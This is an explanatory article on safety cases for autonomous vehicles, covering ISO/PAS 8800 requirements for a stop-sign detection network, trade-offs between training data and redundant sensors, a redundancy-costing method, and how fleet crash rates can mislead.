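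The American standard UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The National Academies explain that each claim in a safety case needs evidence and reasoning, covering design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigation. For example, a diagram of two channels would not be enough to support a claim that they rarely fail together.

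Fu and colleagues describe ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as technology-neutral and focused on design-time processes, so the standards do not require a particular architecture. A developer may use cameras alone if the safety argument holds, but that argument has to explain what happens when the cameras miss something.

### A stop sign, from the vehicle to the network

The British Standards Institution published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 by Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. It concerns a camera network that finds traffic signs, and it begins with the car rather than the network. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They combine this with the number of signs it will meet, its speed and braking, and the number of frames in which it can see each sign. The result is three requirements for the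 learned component:

- It detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It does not report a stop sign where there is none. The limit is 99% per frame, presumably meaning that more than 99% of such frames must be free of false reports.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car travelling at up to about 61 km/h can stop comfortably within 80 metres, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s². If the decision software waits another half second to collect more frames, the highest suitable speed falls to about 58 km/h. Waiting filters out false alarms, so designers can accept a less accurate network if the car drives slightly slower.

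A network can meet the 95% requirement by detecting 19 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth, provided all 20 are in view for equally long. If the car meets 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it could drive past ten of them. The requirement therefore protects the car only if misses are scattered across signs or another channel detects the signs that the network persistently misses. A second requirement could limit the share of signs missed completely. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 3,000 different signs without a complete miss to show that the car misses fewer than one in 1,000.

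Hawkins next translates the three requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The network must score at least 0.90 out of 1 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction. Developers must also justify the claim that reaching this score satisfies the three requirements.

That step is harder than it looks, because the score measures how well boxes overlap in the image, not distances on the road. Suppose a sign 80 metres away fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels, and the network draws a box of 18 by 18 pixels inside it. The overlap is a good 81%, but if the software estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, it places the sign almost 9 metres too far away, far outside the limit of 1.2 metres. The surrounding system would have to correct this, perhaps with a map or another sensor.

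The data requirements follow from the same analysis. The example starts with about 52,000 images from German roads. The team removes images of signs that do not occur in Britain, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, and adds artificial images because too few of the originals show heavy rain. People who did not develop the network then assemble separate data to verify it.

In these tests, the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the component's developers to report such limits to the engineers responsible for the whole system. The work then divides roughly as follows.

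| Problem | Work on the component | Work on the surrounding system | Strategy in the surrounding system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | Detect signs in 95% of frames | Combine frames and other channels | Tolerance |
| False sign | Limit false reports | Compare with the car's location | Tolerance |
| Thick fog | Find the level at which the score drops | Restrict driving to lighter fog | Avoidance |
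| Unusable image | Reject it | Move to a safe state | Mitigation |

The division is useful because it makes each side's assumptions visible. If the network's developers assume that someone else handles fog, they have to report that assumption under the example. Reporting it does not guarantee that the surrounding system can handle fog, so engineers have to test that in the complete car.

### Choosing where to spend the effort

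The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off among the cost of data, the remaining error rate, and the cost and complexity of mitigating errors elsewhere in the system. Data is largely a one-off cost, but a manufacturer pays for a sensor in every car.

Suppose a developer has spent $1 million on training data and, under the power law used earlier, needs ten times as much data to halve the misses. The extra data would cost $9 million. A radar that catches half of the misses would cost $100 per car. For a fleet of 10,000 cars, the radar would cost $1 million, but above 90,000 cars it would cost more than the data. These prices are invented and leave out the work of integrating and testing the radar, but they suggest why a small robotaxi fleet can justify more hardware per vehicle than a mass-market model can.

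Extra training images and an added radar also remove different errors. The images may teach the network to recognise people in unusual coats, while the radar may help in glare. The National Academies recommend engineering the training data so that error rates are lower in scenarios where mistakes do more harm. Developers could similarly collect the most data where no other layer helps. Traffic lights, which only cameras can read, would then get more data than parked lorries, which lidar also detects.

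Some responses are possible only if the vehicle detects an object early enough. If the cameras detect an unidentified object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies advise slowing down and moving closer, which may allow the vehicle to recognise it. At 72 km/h the vehicle would reach the object in five seconds, and slowing gives it more time. If the object appears at 15 metres, only automatic braking is fast enough.

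Whether a vehicle can stop safely matters just as much, because tolerating errors is more valuable when mitigating them by stopping is dangerous. A delivery robot at walking pace can stop almost anywhere, so its developer can rely on cautious monitors and accept many false alarms. A lorry in a motorway tunnel needs enough working channels to reach the exit.

Developers should also consider how well they can measure each layer. In the earlier example, the vehicle made one hazardous error per 1,000 km, tolerated 99% of these errors and mitigated 95% of the rest. To support the 99% figure, developers need to observe at least 300 errors, all tolerated, which takes about 300,000 km of driving. To support the 95% figure, they need about 60 errors that were not tolerated but were all mitigated. This takes about 6 million km, because only one error in 100 is not tolerated.

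The last layer of protection is the hardest to measure on the road. Engineers can trigger it on a test track, but the staged errors may be easier to handle than real ones. A simple ODD limit is much easier to check, because engineers can see from a log whether the car drove in fog. This is a good reason to prefer a limit when the loss of service is small.

### Matching redundancy to the ODD

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which hardware a driverless vehicle needs. For each driving condition, engineers list the required capabilities, such as measuring the speed of other vehicles. For each fault, they decide whether the vehicle must continue in a degraded mode or only carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. They then check whether enough capability remains overall and in each direction. They compare the costs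 only of designs that pass, so a saving can never make up for insufficient safety.

The model scores a group of sensors as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃),

where each q is one sensor's contribution between 0 and 1. In the paper's example values, fog reduces the contributions to measuring relative speed to 0.18 for a camera, 0.33 for a lidar and 0.90 for a radar. One sensor of each kind scores about 0.95. If the radar fails, the other two score 0.45. The formula looks like a probability of independent successes, but Ferreira and Fallahi warn that it is only an engineering rule and that common causes need separate treatment.

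They applied the method to an invented city vehicle with 18 elements, including eight sensors. The vehicle had enough capability overall but fell short in particular directions in six cases. The worst shortfall was in measuring relative speed ahead in fog after a radar failure. The design passed once mitigation replaced some of the tolerance, so that after a camera, lidar or radar failure the vehicle only had to reach a minimal risk condition instead of continuing to drive.

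Removing hardware was still difficult. Only the rear camera could be removed, and no two elements could be removed together. Combining sensors worked better, and the best design moved part of the rear lidar's function to the front lidar, saving 5.55% of the lifecycle cost. The saving varied but stayed positive across 5,000 sets of cost assumptions.

Those costs exclude interrupted trips, towing and lost service, which is a serious omission when the cheaper design stops more often. If a vehicle costs $200,000 over its lifetime, the cheaper design saves $11,100. At $300 per extra recovery, 37 recoveries would cancel that saving, even without counting the danger of stopping in traffic.

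The study covers failed, dirty or misaligned hardware, but not wrong outputs from working networks. A vehicle may be able to do without its rear camera after any of the listed hardware faults, yet that camera may be the only sensor that reveals an object the lidar network persistently misses. The study presents its result as a demonstration with synthetic numbers, not as grounds for removing parts from real vehicles. The method would be more useful for learned components if engineers added measured common-cause errors to the list of faults.

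### What fleet crash rates can show

Crash rates measure the result that matters most to the public, but judging them requires many miles of driving and a fair comparison. By RAND's reasoning, the 61.5 million miles counted for Waymo's commercial service are too few to judge its death rate, but injuries are more frequent. At Mobileye's figure of one injury per 50,000 hours and an average speed of 25 mph, human drivers would cause about 49 injuries over that distance. If a fleet caused only ten, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

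The choice of comparison group can still mislead. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in good weather and three in bad weather, and drive a tenth of their miles in bad weather. Their average is 1.2. A robotaxi fleet that drives as well as they do but stops operating in bad weather has a rate of 1.0, which is 17% lower even though the fleet drives no better. The ODD limit protects the fleet's passengers, but some of them may take a human-driven car in bad weather instead, a risk the fleet's rate leaves out. A fair comparison uses the same streets, hours and weather, and counts the same kinds of crash.

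The authors' affiliation matters because the operator usually holds the data. A study by a company's own staff may be correct, but outsiders can check it properly only if the company also publishes its mileage by place, road type and software version. Pooling data from several software versions can hide the effect of a recent update, such as the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

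Even a perfect comparison would not show which strategy made a fleet safer, because fleets can reach the same crash rate in different ways, as the three invented fleets here do. The last column shows what happens if a new common cause, such as unusual fog, lowers the share of errors tolerated to 50% in each fleet and changes nothing else.

| Fleet | Hazardous errors per million km | Tolerated | Rest mitigated | Crashes per million km | Crashes per million km if tolerance falls to 50% |
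|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 99% | 95% | 0.5 | 25 |
| B | 100 | 90% | 95% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1,000 | 95% | 99% | 0.5 | 5 |

Before the fog, a regulator who looked only at crashes would have judged the three fleets equally safe. To tell them apart, the regulator would need to know how many hazardous errors occurred, how many errors other channels compensated for, and how often the fallback took over. Developers could also replay recorded drives with one layer switched off, although a replay cannot fully show how other road users would have reacted.
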